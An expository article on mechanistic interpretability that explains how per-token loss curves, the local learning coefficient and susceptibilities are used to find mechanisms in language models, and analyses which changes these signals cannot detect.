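# What Loss Curves and Susceptibilities Miss About a Neural Network's Mechanisms

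## How loss curves and susceptibilities are used to find mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the parts of its computation that produce that behaviour. Much of the work concerns language models, which read a text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and give a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Nobody designs the resulting computation, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards, usually starting from a behaviour they already know about.

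The induction circuit is the best-known case. If a text has contained "The cat sat on the mat" and now continues with "The cat", a language model will typically raise the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this to attention heads, the units of a transformer network that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. One copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The other, the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely now. Whatever the tokens A and B are, if B followed A earlier, the circuit promotes B after another A.

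Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by feeding their models a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the earlier copy of the token that would come next in the repetition and raised that token's score. This is a good test, but researchers would only think to build it if they already had repetition in mind.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, call an analysis top-down when the researcher chooses a skill in advance and then measures it. In their bottom-up alternative, the researcher first groups data that behave alike during training, then asks what the members of each group have in common. Bottom-up methods are task-agnostic, and their appeal is that they can cover more of a network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory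 and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, observe that researchers usually assemble accounts of circuits by hand, one task and one moment of training at a time, whereas a program can repeat a generic measurement over every part of a network. A perfect bottom-up search would list all of a network's mechanisms, including those nobody had suspected, but whether any real search comes close depends on what its measurements can detect.

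### Mechanisms, components and losses

A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that does an identifiable job, such as copying the token that followed the current word when it appeared earlier. A component is a subset of the weights, usually one attention head, whose role a researcher wants to measure. A mechanism need not match a single component. In one much-studied transformer with 3 million weights and 16 heads, the induction circuit includes five heads, and a single head can contribute to several jobs.

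Researchers usually test a component by ablation, which means removing or replacing its output and seeing what changes. The replacement may be zero or the component's average output over many inputs, and Ji and colleagues stress that the result depends on this choice. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, the models lost much of their ability to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. Measurements taken without intervening cannot provide this kind of causal evidence.

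Task-agnostic methods start from losses. The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token in its context. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of about 4.6. The same word in two contexts, such as "sat" after "The cat" and after "We all", counts as two data points. Averaging the per-token losses over a dataset gives the aggregate loss, whose curve engineers watch during training.

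To follow either quantity through training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Pythia-1B, an open language model, has 154 public checkpoints. Researchers also need probe data, which are the tokens in context on which they measure the quantity.

### Grouping tokens by their loss curves

A token's loss curve is its loss measured at every checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field, calls these curves "the finest-grained localisation instrument" for learning over the course of training. They look quite different from the aggregate curve, which mostly falls smoothly.

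An early and simple grouping used only the start and end of each curve. In *Rho-1*, Lin and colleagues (2024) continued training a model with about a billion weights on mathematical web text and tracked the loss on roughly 320,000 validation tokens. They sorted the tokens into four groups by whether the loss stayed high, stayed low, fell, or rose. Loss rose on 12 per cent of the tokens, even though the model improved on average.

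More recent work describes the whole shape. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that a typical token's loss stays on a high plateau, drops within a limited stretch of training and then settles on a lower plateau. They fitted each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(k(t − τ))]

Here t is the training step, ℓ_post is the level of the final plateau, Δ is the size of the drop, k is its steepness, and σ is a sigmoid function that rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ marks the middle of the drop. It matters most for grouping tokens, because they differ mainly in when their loss falls. When Wang and colleagues repeated training from different random starting points, the loss on the same token fell at about the same time and with much the same shape, which suggests that the timing is not an accident of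 one run. The sigmoid is a convenient way to pick out the main drop in a noisy curve, but it can't describe both drops when a token's loss falls twice.

Kangaslahti and colleagues used an algorithm to form the groups. They trained a small transformer with 9 million weights to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and set aside 1,250 sums containing 5,000 answer tokens as probe data. Every 20 training steps, they recorded the loss on each of those tokens. They represented each token's history as a list of numbers, which can be the losses themselves, the changes between consecutive measurements, or the absolute sizes of those changes. They clustered these lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, doesn't require a fixed number of clusters, and marks isolated points as outliers. They discarded the outliers and looked at what the tokens in each cluster had in common.

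This last step is easy for sums, since the experimenters know which skills each answer digit requires. Natural text needs more judgement. In an experiment on English Wikipedia that used a finer decomposition of the loss, the same researchers named the behaviours only after forming the clusters. They labelled each cluster by the parts of speech that covered at least 70 per cent of its members, then refined the labels by reading the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre.

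These methods rely on the assumption that tokens whose losses fall together probably depend on something the network learned at that moment. This is reasonable, but it can be wrong in two ways. The network may learn two unrelated skills at the same time, so that their tokens merge into one cluster. A token may also depend on several skills learned at different times, and its curve will mix them. In the addition experiment, clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the position of the digit (units, tens and so on) but not carrying. Even in the cluster with the highest share of carries, only about half of the tokens involved one.

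Loss curves group data and show when learning happened, but even where the clusters are clean, they do not show where in the network it happened. Finding that location requires a measurement that involves the weights.

### The local posterior and the local learning coefficient

The loss is like a landscape over all possible weight settings, with the trained network near the bottom of a valley. The loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly changes in others, even when the weights move a long way. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the shape of such valleys. It is meant for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

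Researchers explore the valley by drawing weight settings at random from a distribution called the local posterior. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write it in the form now in common use:

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖² }

Here, w is a complete setting of the weights, w₀ is the trained setting, and L_n(w) is the aggregate loss on n data samples. The factor nβ controls how heavily a high loss counts against a setting, and γ controls how heavily distance from w₀ counts against it. A likely draw therefore lies near the trained weights and predicts the data almost as well. Ji and colleagues compare the procedure to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and recording how high each one comes to rest.

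The local learning coefficient, or LLC, condenses the shape of the valley into one number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take all the weight settings near w₀ whose loss exceeds the trained loss by less than a small tolerance ε, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor it follows a power law:

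V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. For the two-weight loss w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, λ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the area. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance still leaves about 84 per cent of the area. A lower LLC thus means more freedom to vary the weights without raising the loss much. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved.

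Nobody can measure that volume directly in a network with millions of weights. The estimator uses the marbles instead:

λ̂ = nβ · [ average of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w₀) ]

If the loss rises quickly around the trained weights, the draws have a higher loss than w₀ and the estimate is large. Multiplying by nβ corrects for the width of the distribution, since a larger nβ keeps the draws closer to the minimum. For a quadratic minimum with d weights, the average excess loss is d/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2, and it is lower when the loss is flat in some directions.

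The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a procedure similar to ordinary training. Each step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w₀ and adds random noise. Over many steps, SGLD visits weight settings roughly in proportion to their probability. To get an LLC for one component, the experimenter lets SGLD change only that component's weights and holds all the others at their trained values.

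In larger models, these draws may not be very local. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that sampling with the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward w₀ was strong enough to prevent this, the distribution no longer reflected the data. The theory also assumes that w₀ is at a minimum of the loss, but real training stops near one at best. LLC estimates are therefore safest to use for comparing checkpoints or components measured in the same way.

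### Susceptibility: the response of a component to a token

The LLC of a component is still one number for a whole dataset, whereas susceptibilities split this kind of information up by token. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Structural Inference*, using an idea from physics. Physicists learn about the inside of a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring its response. For a language model, a small change in the data plays the role of the field.

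The susceptibility measures how much the expected excess loss of a chosen component C changes when one token y, in one context x, gets slightly more weight in the data. The extra weight slightly shifts the aggregate loss of every parameter setting, which shifts the local posterior. If h is the extra weight and φ_C is the component's excess loss, the susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ_C changes with h at h = 0, divided by nβ.

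Retraining or resampling for every token would be hopeless, but a short calculation makes it unnecessary. The probability of a weight setting contains the factor exp{−nβL(w)}. Adding weight to the token changes L(w) at the rate ℓ_xy(w) − L(w), the token's loss minus the aggregate loss, so differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβ times that difference. The probabilities must still sum to one, and correcting for this subtracts a product of two averages. An average of products minus a product of averages is a covariance. Dividing by nβ leaves

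χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Physicists call this kind of identity a fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains the parallel in detail. In practice, the network's first-order response to any small change in the data can be estimated from its random fluctuations under the present data, and the same draws can be used for every token.

The three ingredients are these:

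- φ_C is the rise in aggregate loss, L(w) − L(w₀), when only the weights of component C vary and all others stay at their trained values.
- ℓ_xy is the loss on token y in context x.
- L is the aggregate loss. Subtracting it removes changes that affect all tokens alike and keeps what is particular to this one.

Estimation takes two runs of the sampler. In one, only the weights of C move. In the other, all weights move. Because φ_C makes sense only with the other weights held fixed, Baker and colleagues use the restricted run for every average that involves it, and the unrestricted run for the token's average loss relative to L:

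χ̂ = −⟨(L − L₀)(ℓ_xy − L)⟩_C + ⟨L − L₀⟩_C · ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all

L₀ is the loss at the trained weights, the angle brackets denote averages over draws, and the subscripts identify the run. They used four independent chains of 100 draws each for their 3-million-weight transformer, with nβ set to 30 and γ to 300. They consider the quality of the sampling the method's main limitation, because successive draws resemble one another and the effect of settings like these on the result is poorly understood.

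An invented example shows how the sign works. It ignores the unrestricted run and uses three draws in which a head's weights have moved, raising the aggregate loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. In the same draws, the loss on a certain token, relative to the aggregate, is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The prediction of that token gets worse as the damage to the head increases, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility, which has a minus sign, is negative (about −0.0013). If the token's relative losses were 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 instead, the susceptibility would be about +0.0013.

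A negative susceptibility therefore suggests that the component helps to predict the token, which Baker and colleagues call expression. A positive one suggests that the component makes the token less likely, which they call suppression. Suppression isn't necessarily a fault, since a head that raises the probability of another continuation will lower the probability of this one as a side effect. Researchers subtract the component's mean over all tokens before reading the sign, so "negative" means lower than usual for that component.

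An ablation replaces a component's output, while a susceptibility measures how two losses vary together as the component's weights change. In the small transformer, susceptibilities had almost no correlation across tokens with either the effects of ablation or the token's own loss. They therefore contain information that the other two measurements lack, but the low correlation does not by itself show that this information is about mechanisms.

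### From a table of responses to clusters

The estimates for many tokens and components form a table with one row per token in context and one column per component. Each row is that token's response profile, which has 16 entries in the 3-million-weight transformer, one for each head. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed such tables at several checkpoints of that model and found that the rows gradually separated into groups during training.

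Tokens with similar rows get similar responses from the same heads, and researchers hope this means the network predicts them in similar ways. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this hope. It breaks the data's statistics into patterns, each pairing a kind of context with a kind of continuation, and shows that a token's row is a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar weights and therefore similar rows.

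Their clustering procedure, on the small model Pythia-14M, ran as follows. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections of text, among them computer code, legal opinions and scientific papers, which made 780,000 rows. They rescaled every column to mean zero and equal spread. This prevents heads with large responses from dominating, and Elliott and Murfet show that it also removes an unknown scale factor that the sampling leaves in each column. Next they subtracted the mean of every row. Without that step the strongest pattern in the table would be one in which all heads respond alike, and it would swamp the differences between heads. (In the 3-million-weight model, the leading pattern alone accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in each layer.)

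They then linked each row to its nearest neighbours to form a network of tokens, and searched it for sets with low conductance, meaning that few of a set's links lead out of it. The search produced 510 clusters. As with loss curves, a person still has to read the members of a cluster and decide what they share.

Measuring susceptibilities is expensive enough to limit how many checkpoints researchers can study. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring all 384 attention heads at a single checkpoint costs around $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Computing per-token losses takes only one pass of the data through each checkpoint.

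### What it means for a mechanism to be invisible

There are thus four signals in play, and they summarise the network at different levels of detail.

| Signal | What one reading belongs to | What it is computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate loss | a checkpoint | average loss at the trained weights |
| Per-token loss | a token in context | loss on that token at the trained weights |
| LLC | a checkpoint, or one component of it | average loss at sampled weights nearby, compared with the trained weights |
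| Susceptibility | a token paired with a component | how the average loss and the token's loss vary together over nearby weights |

A mechanism is invisible to a signal on given probe data if the signal's readings would be the same with or without the mechanism, up to estimation error. The comparison can be between checkpoints from before and after the mechanism formed, or between two networks, only one of which has it.

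The aggregate loss is an average of per-token losses, so a mechanism that changes no per-token loss on the probe data cannot change the aggregate loss on the same data. A mechanism can change per-token losses without changing the aggregate, though, because decreases on some tokens can offset increases on others. The LLC and the susceptibility both depend on how losses change when the weights move, so two networks with identical losses on every probe token may still differ in them. The loss can also change when they don't. For example, adding a constant to a token's loss leaves every covariance with that loss unchanged.

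A mechanism can be visible in a signal even when clustering fails to separate it from others, and a better clustering could then recover it. In the addition experiment, the plain loss curves gave no clean cluster for carrying, but that alone does not prove that learning to carry left the per-token losses unchanged. If a mechanism is invisible, meaning that the readings do not differ at all, no clustering algorithm will help, and the only remedy is another signal or other probe data. For example, an induction circuit can affect the per-token losses on a text full of recurring names but not on a list of words in which nothing repeats.

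## Which changes a susceptibility cannot register

Better probe data can reveal an induction circuit, but susceptibilities cannot detect some changes in a network, whatever text a researcher chooses. A susceptibility is a covariance between two losses over weight settings near the trained ones, and this definition excludes some kinds of change. Researchers' choices about which components to measure and how to rescale the results exclude others. Much of the mathematics comes from Elliott and Murfet, whose primer explains the theory behind the method.

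### Moving along a level set

All weight settings with the same aggregate loss form a level set. Near a trained neural network, this set usually contains more than one point. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that only the product ab affects its predictions. If its aggregate loss is (ab − 1)², then (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and every other pair whose product is 1 have a loss of zero. These pairs form a curve, and the weights could move along it during training without changing any prediction.

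Elliott and Murfet give a general condition for this, essential uniqueness, under which all weight settings on the level set of the minimum assign the same probabilities to every token. Per-token losses depend only on these probabilities, so they are constant along the level set. It is therefore impossible to tell from the losses where on the set the network lies, however many tokens a researcher measures.

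The condition holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly, because then only settings that reproduce it can reach the minimum loss. This guarantee covers only contexts that can occur in the data. A language model is also very unlikely to match the distribution of human text exactly, so two settings with the same aggregate loss may well predict differently. For example, one might have a loss 0.1 higher on one token and 0.1 lower on another, equally common token. Moving between two such settings changes the per-token losses. The argument is therefore strict only for moves that leave the network's function unchanged.

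The shape of the loss around the network can still vary along the set. In the toy model, the curvature across the valley is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The LLC is still 1/2 at both points, because the volume of good settings shrinks as the square root of the tolerance in each case, and only the constant in front differs.

The LLC does vary on other level sets. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the previous section is zero along both axes. At a point on the axis w₁ = 0, away from the origin, the loss rises as the square of the distance from the axis, and the LLC is 1/2. On the axis w₂ = 0, again away from the origin, it rises as the fourth power, and the LLC is 1/4. The LLC can therefore distinguish solutions with exactly equal loss, and *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses it to tell apart two algorithms for matching brackets. If two solutions have different LLCs,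 the geometry around them differs, but it may also differ when the LLCs are equal.

A difference in geometry need not mean a difference in mechanism either. Suppose the component is the weight a, with b fixed. If the local posterior contained only the loss, the draws of a would spread ten times as widely at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), but b is ten times smaller there, so the product ab would vary by the same amount and the susceptibilities would be equal. The pull towards the trained weights prevents this cancellation because it limits the movement of a itself. With Baker and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), the variance of ab is about 0.0028 at (1, 1) and 0.00003 at (10, 0.1), so the raw susceptibilities differ greatly even though the two models do the same multiplication.

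Ji and colleagues found that this kind of choice matters in a real model. They measured how 144 components responded to sampled weight changes under two priors that let the weights move by different amounts in different directions. The two resulting rankings correlated at 0.72 on synthetic inputs and 0.56 on natural text.

### How curvature weights each direction

To see which changes a covariance emphasises, it helps to begin with a regular minimum, meaning an isolated one around which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Close to such a minimum, and with suitable axes, the loss is approximately

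L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ½ · Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ²

Here uᵢ is the distance moved along axis i, and cᵢ is the curvature along that axis, an eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). The local posterior contains the factor exp{−nβL(w)}, which is a bell curve along each axis with variance 1/(nβcᵢ). The distances uᵢ vary independently.

Now take any two quantities φ and ψ that depend on the weights. Over short distances each changes in proportion to its slopes, so their covariance is a sum over the axes of slope times slope times variance:

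Cov[φ, ψ] ≈ (1/nβ) · Σᵢ (1/cᵢ) · (∂φ/∂uᵢ) · (∂ψ/∂uᵢ)

This is the leading term of the Laplace expansion, which approximates an integral by its contribution from near the minimum. The remaining terms are smaller by at least another factor of nβ.

Flat directions dominate because of the factor 1/cᵢ. If the slopes are equal, a direction of curvature 100 contributes a hundredth as much as one of curvature 1. The draws hardly move along the steep direction, so there is little variation to correlate.

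Small weight changes in a steep direction raise the loss sharply, so a mechanism that depends on precisely set weights may contribute little to the covariance. Ablation doesn't weight directions this way, because it makes a large change however steep the loss is. This may partly explain why Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and the effects of ablation.

In practice, the pull towards the trained weights reduces the differences in variance between directions. It adds γ to the denominator, so the variance becomes 1/(nβcᵢ + γ). With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the variances for curvatures of 1 and 100 are 1/330 and 1/3,300, a ratio of ten instead of a hundred. The variances for curvatures of 0.01 and 1 are nearly equal. The pull therefore makes the small-model studies less biased towards flat directions than they would be without it, but it also introduces the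 dependence on the scale of the weights described above.

### Why a component's excess loss needs the next order

The leading term is nonzero only if both quantities have a nonzero slope at the trained weights. A per-token loss normally does, since some small change to the weights would lower the loss on that token while raising it on others. But a component's excess loss φ_C has zero slope in every direction, because the aggregate loss is at its minimum there. Every product in the sum is then zero, so the component's susceptibility depends on the next terms of the expansion, which are of order 1/(nβ)².

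If the aggregate loss along a single weight direction u is exactly quadratic, ½cu², the draws fall equally often at u and −u. The excess loss is the same at both points. If a token's loss rises linearly with u, it changes by opposite amounts at the two points, so the products cancel. The covariance between the two losses is then exactly zero however steep the line is, even though moving the weight changes the token's loss.

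If the valley is lopsided, the cancellation fails, because the draws wander further on the gentler side. Elliott and Murfet add a term (α/6)u³ to the loss and obtain

Cov[u², u] ≈ −2α / (c³(nβ)²)

With α = 0 the valley is symmetric again and the covariance disappears.

For the excess loss of a whole network, K = L(w) − L(w₀), the corresponding result is

Cov[K, ℓ − L] ≈ 1/(2(nβ)²) · [ Σᵢ (ℓᵢᵢ − cᵢ)/cᵢ − Σᵢ (ℓᵢ/cᵢ) · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼⱼ/cⱼ ]

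Here ℓᵢ and ℓᵢᵢ are the slope and curvature of the token's loss along axis i. The T's are third derivatives of the aggregate loss and measure how lopsided it is.

The first sum compares the curvature of the token's loss with that of the aggregate and adds up the differences over all directions. It averages to zero over the data, and Elliott and Murfet think it doesn't show which tokens depend on which directions. The double sum does show this, because it multiplies each of the token's slopes by a factor specific to the direction. It is zero when the third derivatives are zero, as they are for an exactly quadratic loss.

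Elliott and Murfet take the structured susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues measured as direct evidence that a real network's loss has nonzero third derivatives. This inference is less secure for a table of attention heads, because the comparison of curvatures in each head's column covers only that head's weights. The comparison can therefore differ between heads and produce some structure by itself. Nobody expects a trained network's loss to be exactly quadratic, so the result is more useful as a matter of degree. The more symmetric the valley is in the directions of one head, the less that head's susceptibilities depend on the slopes of the tokens' losses.

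If training is incomplete and the aggregate loss still has a slope at w₀, the leading term is no longer zero. Its denominator has one fewer factor of nβ than those of the terms that describe the shape of the minimum, so even a modest slope could make it outweigh them.

### When the minimum is not regular

Neural networks generally have singular rather than regular minima. The Hessian has zero eigenvalues there, so 1/cᵢ is undefined in the directions where cᵢ is zero. Influence functions, an older way of estimating how a change in the data affects a model, have the same problem because they multiply by the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist when an eigenvalue is zero.

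Elliott and Murfet reply that the covariance itself needs no inverse, so it is well defined and researchers can estimate it from draws even when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. To analyse it, they separate the directions in which the loss is quadratic, where the formulas above apply, from those in which the loss starts with cubic or higher terms, where singular learning theory applies. They also cite a proof that, for singular models, the estimates converge to the true susceptibilities as nβ grows and β shrinks.

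The bias towards flat directions becomes stronger in this setting. Along a direction where the loss rises as v⁴, the variance of the draws falls as 1/√(nβ), more slowly than the 1/(nβ) of a quadratic direction. The variance of v is about twice that of a quadratic direction with curvature 1 at nβ = 30, and nearly 19 times as large at nβ = 3,000.

A covariance can be well defined and still miss a change. Suppose the aggregate loss is ½cu², which doesn't depend on v, while moving along v lowers one token's loss and raises another's by the same amount. The excess loss depends only on u, and the two tokens' losses depend only on v. Since u and v vary independently under the posterior, neither token's loss covaries with the excess loss. The susceptibility also subtracts the aggregate loss, but this shifts every token's susceptibility by the same constant. Both tokens therefore have the same susceptibility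 as a token that v doesn't affect. A head's weights could shift probability from one group of tokens to another in this way without the head's susceptibilities registering it.

The problem comes from using the excess loss as the measured quantity. A covariance between the two tokens' own losses would be clearly negative. Elliott and Murfet describe a table of such covariances, called the influence matrix. It shows which tokens' losses vary together, but it doesn't attribute that variation to a component unless the sampler moves only that component's weights.

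### Changes that no reweighting reaches

Susceptibilities can also run in the other direction, from a desired change in the network to a change in the data that would cause it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let μ be the list of the components' average excess losses under the posterior, and let dh be a list of small changes in the weights given to the tokens. To first order, and leaving out a factor of nβ,

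dμ = χ · dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities with one row per component and one column per token. Whatever dh is, the resulting dμ is a combination of the columns.

An invented example has two heads and three tokens, whose columns are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). Every reweighting of these tokens changes both heads' averages by the same amount, so none can raise one and lower the other. The change (1, −1) therefore lies in the left null space, the set of directions at right angles to every column. Adding a fourth token with the column (1, 0) would make this change possible. In the simplest case, which involves a single quantity, a reweighting leaves the quantity's average unchanged if the covariance is zero. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) illustrates this with *susceptibilities* for reward models, which score the answers of other models.

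The null space limits what a researcher can learn or bring about through the data. Such a change can still happen for another reason, such as a different random starting point, and μ can still be measured. If one head's average rises and the other's falls between two checkpoints, the LLCs of the two heads will show the change directly.

Some reweightings also change none of the measured averages. Baker and colleagues drew samples of about 163,680 tokens and measured 16 heads. A table with 16 rows and that many columns has at least 163,664 independent reweightings to which no head responds at first order. Most distinctions one could draw between tokens therefore do not show up in these averages.

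Gordon and colleagues argue that this is often appropriate. In their theory, two tokens that differ only in a pattern the model doesn't respond to have nearly the same row, which they interpret as the model not understanding the pattern. But the chosen components may also show no response because weights outside them handle the pattern, or because the response is of a kind that the excess loss doesn't register.

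Exact zeros are rare in measured data, but very weak directions are common. In the 3-million-weight transformer, Wang and Murfet found that the five strongest patterns across the 16 heads accounted for 99.07 per cent of the variance in the susceptibilities. The other eleven accounted for the remaining 0.93 per cent, so their typical strength was about 3 per cent of the strongest pattern's.

Reversing the equation means dividing by these strengths, which magnifies any estimation error in the weak directions. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularisation, which damps the weak directions. This stabilises the answer but treats a weakly reachable change as almost unreachable. This analysis covers very small changes to the data. A large reweighting may produce changes that the first-order equation rules out, and Wang and Murfet leave open when the approximation breaks down.

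### What the choice of components leaves out

A change can have its own column only if it occurs in a component that researchers chose to measure. The small-model studies measure the 16 attention heads of a transformer without MLP layers, which process each position separately in most language models. They do not measure the weights that turn tokens into vectors or those that turn the final vectors into probabilities. A change in those weights may still affect the table indirectly, since a head's excess loss depends on the values at which the other weights are fixed, but the table would not show where the change occurred. Elliott and Murfet name MLP layers and the parameters of normalisation layers as other possible components.

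Whole heads are also rather coarse units. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues compare tokens only by their rows, so two skills that use the same heads in the same proportions will have tokens that lie close together, even if each skill relies on different weights inside those heads. Smaller components might separate the two skills, but the sampler has to run again for every component. Even with 16 heads, Wang and Murfet estimate that one checkpoint takes about 40 million forward passes (single runs of the model on a text), nearly three times the computation needed to train the small model.

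Wang and Murfet also report that they can leave out many heads and still get similar results. Researchers can therefore follow known patterns with less computation, but the similar results are weak evidence that the omitted heads contribute nothing. A pattern specific to one of those heads would disappear along with it, and the remaining results could look much the same.

Rescaling the columns removes the unknown factor left by the sampling, but it also removes real differences in how strongly the heads respond. If a head's response to every token doubled between two checkpoints, its rescaled column would not change. Rescaling does help reveal the induction circuit, which Wang and Murfet found less clearly separated from the other heads in the raw table.

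### Responses shared by all heads

Subtracting each row's mean before clustering (row-centring) discards more information. It removes any response that all heads share and keeps only the differences between them. With four heads, the rows (3, 3, 3, 3) and (−2, −2, −2, −2) both become (0, 0, 0, 0), while (3, 3, 3, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5).

In the 3-million-weight transformer, the shared response accounts for nearly all the variance. Baker and colleagues ran a principal component analysis of each layer, which finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variance, then the next, and so on. The first component was uniform across the heads and accounted for 95.34 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.14 per cent in the second. Gordon and colleagues describe row-centring as equivalent to removing this component. This is exactly true only if the component gives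 every head equal weight, but it must be close to true for this model.

The shared pattern was positive for the ends of words, closing brackets and induction patterns, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model having learned to divide a stream of tokens into words. If they are right, row-centring removes the trace of one of the most basic things the model learned.

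The formula for the estimate offers a second, less interesting explanation. A little algebra turns the estimator from the previous section into

χ̂ = −Cov_C[L − L₀, ℓ_xy − L] + ⟨L − L₀⟩_C · ( ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C )

The covariance is specific to the head and the token. The factor in front of the brackets depends only on the head. The brackets contain the difference between the token's relative loss when all weights move and its relative loss when only the head's weights move. If moving a single head's weights has little effect on the token's relative loss, this difference is almost the same for every head.

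After the columns are rescaled, this part adds nearly the same number to a token's entry for each head. It reflects how fragile the prediction is when the whole network is disturbed, and it would appear even for a head that had nothing to do with the token. We can't tell from the algebra how much of the first component comes from this part, but we could find out by computing the two parts of the estimate separately and comparing them.

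Looking past the shared response has strong practical support. The second principal component held only 1.83 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second, yet it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four independently trained models. To test the connection, Wang and Murfet retrained the model with a loss weight of zero on the tokens that this component most strongly associated with induction, and induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two or four, the heads formed earlier than usual.

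A pattern with about 2 per cent of the variance therefore corresponded to the model's best-understood mechanism, and without row-centring the distances between tokens would hardly reflect it. Other small shares of variance, including the 0.93 per cent in the eleven weakest directions, may not be noise either. Researchers can keep the shared response by storing each token's row mean before subtracting it and analysing those means separately. This preserves all the information in the table while preventing the shared response from dominating the clusters.

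## Effects that disappear when losses are averaged

Averaging losses or susceptibilities over many tokens can hide a mechanism that affects very few of them, or one that lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others. Recording each token's value separately helps in both cases. It helps less when predicting a token requires several skills, because that token's loss already mixes their effects.

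### Mechanisms that affect few tokens

Suppose a mechanism forms between two checkpoints and lowers the loss by 1 nat (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on 10 of 10,000 probe tokens. This is a large improvement on those ten tokens, because it multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. But the average loss over all 10,000 tokens falls by only 0.001 nats.

Other changes to the weights also move the losses. Suppose they add an independent random change to each token's loss, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nat. The standard error of the mean over all 10,000 tokens is then 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005 nat, five times the size of the effect, so nobody would notice the effect in the aggregate loss. On the ten affected tokens alone, the average change is 1 nat with a standard error of 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16 nat, so it is about six standard errors from zero.

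That comparison is only possible if the researcher knows which ten tokens to look at. Selecting every token whose loss fell by more than 1 nat would catch about five of them, along with about 227 others that passed by chance. More probe data would help, but it would take 2.25 million tokens to bring the change in the mean to three standard errors, and any other small improvement in the same interval could still explain it.

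Loss curves do better because they cover many checkpoints. If the noise is independent between checkpoints, averaging each token's loss over 25 checkpoints before the change and 25 after it reduces the noise in the difference from 0.5 to 0.1 nat. The change in each affected token's loss is then ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so a researcher can find these tokens without knowing about the mechanism. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another.

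In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang and colleagues showed that averaging hides such events in large models too. In more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the aggregate loss followed a smooth power law although individual tokens improved in separate steps. The researchers could reconstruct the speed at which the aggregate loss L falls from two ingredients:

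−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(t − τ) dτ

Here p(τ) is the share of tokens whose loss drops around time τ, and g is the average shape of a drop. The formula depends on how many tokens the model learns at each moment but not on which ones. If the tokens of one skill swapped learning times with the same number of tokens from another, the aggregate curve would stay the same.

An earlier theory gives an idea of how rare most skills might be. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn discrete skills, which they called quanta, and that the k-th most common skill is needed on a fraction

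p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of tokens, where the zeta function ζ makes the fractions add up to one. They estimated α at 0.083 from the losses of Pythia models of different sizes. With this value, the mechanism in the example above would be roughly the 57th most common skill. The thousandth would matter on about one token in 22,000, so a set of 10,000 probe tokens would more likely than not contain no example of it.

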